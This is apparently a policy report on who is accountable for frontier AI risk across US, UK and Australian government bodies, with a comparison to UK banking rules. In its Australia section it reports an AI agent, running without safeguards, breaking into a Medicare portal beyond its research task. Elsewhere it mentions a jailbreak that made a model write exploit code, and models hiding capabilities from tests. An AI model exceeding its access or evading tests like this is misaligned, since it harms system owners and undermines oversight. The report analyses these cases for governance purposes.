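Several of these bodies are also short of people or experience. Horizon reported in June that the National Cyber Director's office had a few dozen staff, and that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. Treasury had done very little on AI policy six months earlier. Lawyers at Faegre Drinker (2026) noted doubts about whether Treasury has the authority to coordinate the clearinghouse, and concern that storing unfixed flaws in one place would attract hackers.

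Federal agencies have chief AI officers, but these officials answer for the government's own use of AI. According to Felt and Pan, agencies reported 3,611 such uses in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Treasury's chief AI officer runs an office whose formal duties are mostly internal, so his title does not make him responsible for the models Treasury helps review.

### June 12: an order to withdraw two models

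Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

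A cabinet secretary signed the letter, so it is clearer who decided here than it is for many company releases. How the administration reached the decision is less clear. The NSA director's new role in judging models played no visible part, and officials still had seven weeks to finish designing the test.

### The power Commerce used

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs an export licence, without first consulting the public. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two powers BIS cited. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these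 powers against every foreign person in the world.

Using a model also may not count as an export. A person in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

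Commerce's best reply may be that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished version of a program as an export, even though a skilled person can slowly work out the original code from it.

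Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to Commerce. He thought a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That reading supports blocking dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

### The evidence

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

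David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a different account, saying that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had given the company "only" verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

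Anthropic later repeated the task with other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but CyberScoop also reported that the abilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

Officials may have cared more about what could come next. CyberScoop reported that the Amazon findings convinced them that jailbreaks exposing more dangerous abilities were imminent. That fear was reasonable, since Anthropic considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people, but no agency appears to have published a test to support the prediction. The government also left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the market, although it could do what Fable had done in the report.

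### Who could appeal, and how it ended

The letter had no expiry date and gave customers no way to ask for access back. One customer, Legion LegalTech, is a small company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Its founder says in the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) that it lost Fable without notice in the middle of four projects. Legion sued on June 23. The government withdrew the letter a week later and Legion dropped the case, so the suit ended without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful.

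Anthropic negotiated instead, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on June 30, after BIS reassessed the risk of the wrong people getting the models. Fable became publicly available again on July 1. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

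Anthropic also made promises, including earlier government access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW cited a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick linked lifting the controls to such commitments.

The whole process stayed within one department. Lutnick imposed the controls, his export bureau reassessed the risk, his testing centre checked the safeguards, and he lifted the controls. This probably helped settle the matter in 18 days. It also meant that the only outsider with a formal chance to challenge the evidence was a judge, who never had to rule. If the original letter was a mistake, Anthropic's customers bore much of the harm.

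### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

After June 12, the government could get a company to limit a release without sending a letter. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release.

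OpenAI had agreed to the delay just after a competitor lost its two best models. Because the company agreed, it would be hard to identify a government decision that anyone could appeal. The company and the government can each describe such a delay as the other's choice, a new version of the problem of many hands.

The NSA's request about cryptography was more unusual because it concerned research rather than a release. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

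Anthropic and OpenAI responded on December 5 but did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Caution is reasonable because a method for breaking a widely used code could expose bank transfers and medical records before anyone could replace the code. But the June order covers the testing and early release of models and the repair of software flaws, and gives the government no power to direct a company's research. The NSA does not appear to have published a rule on when it may make such a request, how long a pause should last or who could review it.

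The NSA protects government networks, but it also gathers intelligence, and an unpublished weakness in a foreign government's codes could be very useful to it. The NSA also decides which of the two companies' models count as covered, so the companies have a reason to stay on good terms with it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries. If she is right, a long pause would mainly delay the people trying to build replacements.

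### A licensing system, or an emergency response

Critics on the left and right say this amounts to licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every developer, so the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, worries that a president could give early access to only one political party, or approve a model from a company in which his family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so suspicion about its motives was predictable.

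Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "the worst version" of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser on AI, found the move "baffling", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He pointed out that the administration was loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China while cutting off close allies who used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems.

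Secrecy also affects competition. Rothrock wrote that a business can plan around strict rules if it can read them, and that companies inside the framework now know rules their competitors do not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) made a similar point about open-source developers, whom officials had largely left out when they previewed the framework.

Defenders of the administration put more weight on speed. A new model can spread to millions of users in days, and a hearing before every restriction could take longer than an attack. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that supporters of secrecy cite national security and the still-changing framework. If a list of trusted partners were public, a foreign intelligence service would also know which companies to hack for an unreleased model.

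*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, viewed the order itself more favourably. It argued that any serious regulator would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that President Biden's 2023 order had a weaker foundation for reviewing models.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. Both want Congress to set out the process in public rules, and the think tank also wants access to the courts. Urgency can justify acting first and explaining later, but the government never gave most of the explanation for its action in June. An emergency order could lapse after, say, two weeks unless an official gave written reasons for extending it. This would add little delay.

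The argument for secrecy is also much stronger for some records than for others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours new technology, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the test but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This seems right, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to hide what it can do, but knowing which official makes the decision would not help anyone cheat.

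### Sixty withheld pages

In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the legal authority behind it, and the identities of the trusted partners. It sued on September 1, and the two sides reached an agreement about the records later that month. The administration then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

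The National Cyber Director's office sent the refusal in a letter dated October 30. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter. The framework is seven pages long and is dated July 31, a day before the order's deadline. The government claimed releasing it could cause "grave damage to national security".

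That claim is hard to assess from outside. The order required officials to classify the test but did not call for a classified framework, and Protect Democracy argued that the government had already shown the document to private companies. The final text may include details of the test, but officials could usually black out those passages. They said no part of the 60 pages was fit for release.

The index also shows that the government, when asked for the framework's legal authority, pointed to a draft of the executive order from May, which it also withheld. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI companies, including one letter from Commerce, that identify partners cleared for early access. These partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so that office seems to have a larger part in choosing partners than the order suggests.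 As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### What the new Congress may ask

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in could not force the company to answer. From January, their party will run the committees that can compel it to answer and can also question officials.

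The White House may resist. It has already claimed that some of the withheld records are confidential presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told The Daily Signal that the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice secret. A dispute over this could last for months, but committees could start with questions that need no secret documents:

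- Which official decided that the Amazon report justified the June 12 letter, and did the NSA or CAISI test the jailbreak first?
- Who clears a trusted partner, and can a company that is turned down ask for a review?
- Who can tell a developer to wait when the 30 days are over?
- Under what authority did the NSA ask for a pause in cryptography research?
- Which agency would act if the next dangerous ability were in biology?

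Congress could also change the law. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary framework with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. The bill would give the government clear power to enforce its reviews but leave them with an agency that works mostly in secret. The Center for American Progress proposes instead that the president be able to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Either proposal would need President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

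## The United Kingdom and Australia: lead departments and accountable officials

In the United Kingdom, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries, assigns each serious national risk to a lead department in advance. Under the August 2023 version of the official guide, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, a lead department must watch for the risk, assess how bad it could be, try to prevent it, prepare and rehearse plans, lead the response and organise the recovery. The department's most senior civil servant answers to its secretary of state, who answers to Parliament. Each of these risks therefore has a minister who can be an actor in Bovens's sense and a forum, Parliament, that can question that minister.

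The lead is usually the department that already makes policy on the subject, so the Treasury leads if something disrupts the banks. The lead department shares responsibility for the risk with other departments. It has to work out which of them would need to act and make sure each knows its role, but the guide gives it no power to order them to prepare. A lead department does not fully meet ISO's definition of a risk owner, because it has full authority only over its own part of the work.

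### A list without AI

The guide covers 46 types of emergency, and none of them is about AI. It does cover many of the things an AI model might help to cause:

| What happens in England | Who leads the response |
| --- | --- |
| Terrorists release a virus that a model helped them make | Home Office |
| A model-driven cyberattack shuts down hospitals | Department of Health and Social Care |
| A similar attack cuts off electricity | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
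| A similar attack stops bank payments | Treasury |
| A similar attack disables phone networks | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which closed in 2026 |
| An AI agent escapes its developer's control | No entry |

Organising risks by effect makes sense for the response, because patients need the same help whether a person or an AI model switched off the hospital's computers. It works less well for prevention, because the energy department can make the grid harder to attack but has no reason to ask whether a company in San Francisco should release a model that is good at attacking grids. The guide leaves out a few risks for national security reasons, so AI could have an entry that the public cannot see.

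In February 2026, a Cabinet Office minister told Parliament in a written answer that the 2025 National Risk Register refers to AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). DSIT also kept a separate AI Risk Register, which included scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. In March, another member of Parliament asked how the government coordinated its preparations for such a loss of control. The reply pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That research may show how an agent could escape, but someone also has to decide which ministry would lead the response.

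### The Cabinet Office takes over

On July 22, 2026, the UK government announced that it would break up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), telecoms went to the culture department, while AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

The Cabinet Office therefore now holds frontier AI risk, at least by default. It makes the policy, which is the usual test for a lead department. If nobody knows who should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office also takes charge until the prime minister has chosen someone. But the government does not appear to have published a formal designation, and the July announcement does not mention who inherited the AI Risk Register.

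The move resolved an earlier uncertainty about accountability. The National Audit Office's *use of artificial intelligence in government summary* (2024) had found that a draft strategy for AI in the public sector did not specify whether DSIT or the Cabinet Office was accountable for delivering it. One department is now responsible for both the strategy and its delivery. That department is also supposed to get civil servants using AI quickly while addressing the risks of the most capable models, and these two jobs can conflict. OpenAI reportedly created a similar conflict the same month by putting research and safety under one executive.

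Reorganisations also take time. In August, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that a committee was still waiting for the government's plans for science. At the end of November, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

Several people can now speak for the government on AI. Kanishka Narayan is the minister for AI, Lord Vallance chairs an AI Taskforce that reports to the prime minister, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, speaks about whether Britain needs an AI law. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This makes it clear that he should settle disputes between ministers. But he has too much else to do to manage the risk from week to week,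 and it is less clear who does that for him.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

AISI focuses on serious dangers with security implications. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, a minister told the Commons that it studied how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were matters for others (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

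The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests some models before their release. Narayan (2026) told Parliament on October 12, in a statement titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the institute was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models.

AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, but it also briefs the prime minister directly. Its directors set out their concerns in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Burnham asked them to publish. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

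AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even one the institute thinks is dangerous. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, states that AISI "is not a regulator". Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and they do not have to give it access before a release or tell it about incidents. OpenAI released Astra in September although AISI had been unable to finish testing the model as an agent.

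AISI depends for its evidence on the companies it challenges. It still has some influence, because it is a respected laboratory and a company would not want to explain why it had ignored a public warning from AISI. But AISI can use that influence only if it has seen the model and is willing to criticise it at the risk of losing access to the next one.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Others include the lack of compulsory incident reports, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a release. The MPs think the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. At present, the developer decides for both its customers and the British public.

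This committee's report covers the subject well. But the committee formally oversees the business department, so its members don't normally question the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for AISI and AI strategy.

### Losing access to the models

In June 2026, US export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models. That summer, the British government ordered a review of what losing access to frontier models would mean for the country. In July, a parliamentary committee argued that the US restrictions showed how a foreign power could take away important technology, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

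The institute's access also proved vulnerable. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited British press reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The next day Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access. AISI therefore needs the cooperation of both the developer and the US government, and even a company that wants British testers may not be allowed to give them access.

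Reynolds uses this dependence to argue against a British AI law. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), he told the BBC that such a law could cut the country off from the newest models. The worry is reasonable, because the UK is a much smaller market than the EU and a developer could release its models later in Britain.

But goodwill did not protect Britain's access to the models this year, and some places have passed AI laws without losing access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code, although the European Commission can fine them. California also has an AI law, though developers can hardly stop doing business in the state where many of them are based. The risk of losing access also depends on what a British law would require. A duty to report serious incidents would be a small burden on companies and seems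 unlikely to drive them away, but a power to halt releases might.

Burnham prefers an international agreement. He wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, while Britain holds the group's presidency. It would include prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. In the meantime, according to the Prime Minister's Office, he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with testing.

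### The lesson from Covid-19

In July 2024, the first report of the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, found the lead-department model unfit for emergencies that affect the whole system of government. The health department had been the lead for pandemics, and its main plan was for influenza. When a different virus arrived, the government closed schools, paid millions of people's wages and restricted travel. A health ministry could not have prepared any of these measures by itself. The inquiry recommended abolishing lead departments for whole-system emergencies and making the Cabinet Office responsible for preparing for them, with a committee of senior ministers above it.

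In its January 2025 reply, the government agreed that the Cabinet Office should have a stronger role in these emergencies, but it kept lead departments. It argued that departments have the expertise and the working relationships with their own sectors. This argument has some merit, because Cabinet Office officials do not know how a hospital or a power station works, and the ministries that do might stop paying attention if the Cabinet Office took over all the planning.

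Much of the inquiry's argument applies to AI. A model that finds flaws in common software could help attackers disable hospitals, payments and phone networks in the same week. A different department would lead the response to each attack, all three would compete for the same few security experts, and none would be responsible for finding out whether one model was behind all the attacks. The government now has AI strategy in the Cabinet Office and a committee under the prime minister, which is close to what the inquiry recommended, though apparently for other reasons.

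The argument is weaker for harms that stay within one sector. If criminals use AI mainly to defraud pensioners, the Home Office can probably handle it without the prime minister. The inquiry also studied how a government prepares for a disaster that it did not cause and could not forbid. A frontier model, by contrast, exists because a company decided to build and release it. Better coordination in government would help Britain cope with the consequences, but it would not give any minister a say in that decision.

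Ministers could also have less time to react than they did with Covid-19, which they watched approach for weeks, because an agent can break into a system overnight. In October Narayan said the government was still "developing our plans" for how to respond when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office was working on them with AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre.

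In late November, before the government had announced that those plans were finished, somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had been used, though the investigation was continuing. He ordered an urgent inquiry into the cause, asked the department to lead a review of the lessons, and asked the head of the civil service to arrange a check of every ministry's defences. This divides the work sensibly between the affected department and the centre of government.

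The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in Parliament, would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not yet cover government services, so the benefits department would not have had to report. The government has promised only to review whether to include them. In October Narayan was also considering whether the new rules should cover loss of control over AI, including near misses.

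### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia had to deal with an incident of this kind in 2026. An OpenAI agent that the company was using internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In Australian time, the main dates were:

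| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
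| About September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while searching through billions of past test and training runs, so the first 54 days of delay are partly due to its failure to monitor the agent properly at the time. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew that its agent had entered a foreign government's system and still took four weeks to send an email. If Australia had had a 72-hour reporting limit like New York's, and the breach had qualified, the agency would have heard by August 15.

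OpenAI sent the message to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real, a normal precaution because such inboxes attract many mistaken reports. But OpenAI had stated in the email that one of its models had found and used the flaw, which alone seems a good reason to telephone somebody senior. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

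Albanese answered for the government in public. He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The same article reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Albanese said that "no personal information" was believed to be among them at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

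On November 23 the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, gave Parliament the emails and texts after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. In them, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Publishing them two months later still compares well with the US government's refusal to release its testing framework.

The breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. It also strengthened the case for an AI safety law, which the government plans to introduce in 2027. Until then, Australia has no law specifically for AI safety, and much depends on what OpenAI chooses to tell the government.

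### Did any accountable official have a duty?

Australia has gone further than most countries in naming individuals. Each federal agency must have an AI accountable official, who provides governance and oversight. Agencies were also due to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026 to lead their AI strategy. socialcyber.co's editorial *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS* notes that one person may hold both posts and also be the agency's head of technology. It warns that such a person will have competing priorities, but that splitting the work among several people could make it unclear who is accountable. Agencies had to settle their position on adopting AI within six months of December 2025, so some chief AI officers may have inherited a strategy they did not help write.

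None of these officials seems to have had a duty that covered the Medicare breach. Their job is to ensure that their own agency adopts and uses AI responsibly. Services Australia did not choose OpenAI's agent and did not know it was there. An accountable official who had done everything the policy required would have had no reason to look for it. The US budget office's memorandum for agencies has the same limit.

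Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, dealt with the breach. He told other executives on September 14 that his team was investigating a possible flaw. He was probably the right person to handle it, because a security team has to repair the portal no matter who broke in, and making a second official responsible for the incident might only have slowed the response.

Nobody at Services Australia could ask OpenAI why the agent had been running without safeguards, or find out which other agencies it had visited. Before it entered the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate body with its own officials. Someone responsible for the whole government would have had to connect the two incidents. The AI Safety Institute looks like a natural candidate, but it would need to hear about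 an incident before the ninth day. If the 2027 law makes companies report such breaches, it should also give them a reporting channel that staff check more than once a day.

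## Why accountability takes years: British banking after 2008 and frontier AI

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required a named person to answer for each key part of a British bank, and regulators can fine that person. This is stricter than Australia's arrangement for its accountable officials. The regime began more than seven years after the worst of the financial crisis, and regulators took another seven years to fine anyone for failing to take reasonable steps to control a risk. At the pace of today's AI companies, a single developer would have released nearly 50 major models in the meantime.

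### From the bail-outs to named managers

The cash cost of rescuing British banks peaked at £133 billion, or more than £2,000 per person, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013). Regulators already had to approve senior bankers individually, but the commission found that this had created "a largely illusory impression of regulatory control". Bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were made collectively, which is Thompson's problem of many hands.

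Parliament set up the commission only in July 2012, after the financial crisis was followed by a second scandal, in which banks had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate (UK Parliament, *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good*, 2013). The commission reported on June 19, 2013, and the government accepted its main recommendations 19 days later (Jennings-Mares, *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?*, 2013). Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act that December.

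The process then slowed. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks and insurers, consulted on the details in July 2014. It published its first final rules on March 23, 2015, according to Mondaq's *UK regulator publishes final rules on new Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015), and the regime started a year later. It covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions in March 2016, added 546 insurers in December 2018 and took in about 48,000 other firms in December 2019, according to *Freedom of Information* (2020), a reply from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The last group had 12 more months to finish certifying their less senior staff, according to the CII's *Good practice guide*.

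The government weakened one part of the plan before it took effect. The commission had wanted managers to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps if regulators successfully acted against their bank for a failure in the area they managed. CMS Law-Now's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) reports that in October 2015 the government replaced this reversed burden of proof with an ordinary duty to take reasonable steps, so the regulator now has to show that a manager fell short. Critics quoted in Mondaq's *Relief For Senior Managers?* thought the government should at least have tried the original rule for a few years, and Kinghorn's *Reversing the Burden* recommends bringing it back. The original rule would have made cases easier for regulators to win, because the manager usually knows most about what happened, but it could also have punished careful managers who had kept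 poor records.

### What a senior manager answers for

Senior managers include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the outside directors who chair the board and its main committees. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the documents that set out their duties.

Each manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. Some duties come with the job, so the finance chief always answers for the bank's financial resources. The bank must assign certain others, such as outsourcing or the whistleblowing system, but can choose who takes them on. A management responsibilities map shows how the whole bank is run and who reports to whom. A supervisor can compare the statements with the map to look for duties that two people share or that nobody has.

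Managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and follows the rules, even when they delegate work. They are judged on what they did rather than on the outcome, so a manager can meet the standard even if a project fails. Ignoring clear warnings could be a breach even if the project went well, though regulators are less likely to find out.

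Banks must also check every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Anyone who hires a senior manager or one of these employees must get references covering the previous six years, which makes it harder to leave a bad record behind by changing employer.

A statement of responsibilities would supply much of what is missing from AI companies' safety frameworks, such as xAI's.

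### The TSB migration

Carlos Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, and became a senior manager on the day the regime began. TSB was about to move its computer services from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one built by its Spanish parent, Sabadell.

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), his statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that was building the system, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

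TSB had planned to move in November 2017 but postponed, and the PRA credits Abarca with a large part in that decision. The new schedule soon slipped too, and TSB did not follow some of its testing plans so that it could keep to the date. Services that moved early had problems, but Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the system was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the assurances from SABIS's own suppliers came with caveats. Parts of these documents described what the companies expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca told the bank in a single paragraph that he was satisfied it could rely on the letter, but the board's papers did not include the letter.

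TSB moved its customers over the weekend of April 20 to 22. Their data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* (2023). TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million. On April 13, 2023, almost five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

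The statement and the register made it easy to see whom to question. The PRA had to prove only that it was unreasonable for Abarca to accept the letter without checking it, not that he wrote faulty code or foresaw the breakdown. The same test would suit an AI executive who approves a release because the team that built a filter says it works.

But Abarca had been the responsible manager for two years before the migration, and that did not prevent the failure. His fine was also small, less than 0.2% of what the bank paid, although the damage to his reputation may have hurt him more.

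### What ten years of evidence can show

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms surveyed said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, and about 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. But firms have a reason to please their regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the roughly 120 firms in the survey were less than a tenth of those the PRA regulated.

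A separate survey of bank employees is more convincing because it asked the people below the managers. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The increase may have had other causes, and the survey also covered more employees by 2019.

Penalties have been rare. In the regime's first four and a half years, firms told the PRA about disciplinary action against senior managers only 16 times, although there were about 7,850 senior management posts. In *Reference Case Number* (2022), the FCA reports opening 71 investigations into senior managers between March 2016 and March 2022. A later FCA reply, also titled *Reference Case Number*, covers 30 investigations closed since January 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, and 28 in no formal action.

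The case against the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, who was fined after Abarca, was only the third to succeed against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*. So few successful cases could mean that managers now behave better or that misconduct is hard to prove.

The government began to reconsider the regime before the Abarca case was over. It announced a review in December 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets out a plan to halve the burden on firms. The plan would remove the yearly certification of junior staff from the law, let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, and leave the details of statements of responsibilities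 to the regulators.

Firms complained that certification required thousands of assessments a year and that they had to update statements for temporary changes, such as cover for an absent manager. Those complaints seem fair. A few respondents worried that responsibilities would become less clear, but the plan keeps the senior managers and their duties. The bigger risk is that regulators can relax their own rules more easily than Parliament can amend an act. The government announced a bill for the legal changes in May 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026).

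### A calendar for frontier AI

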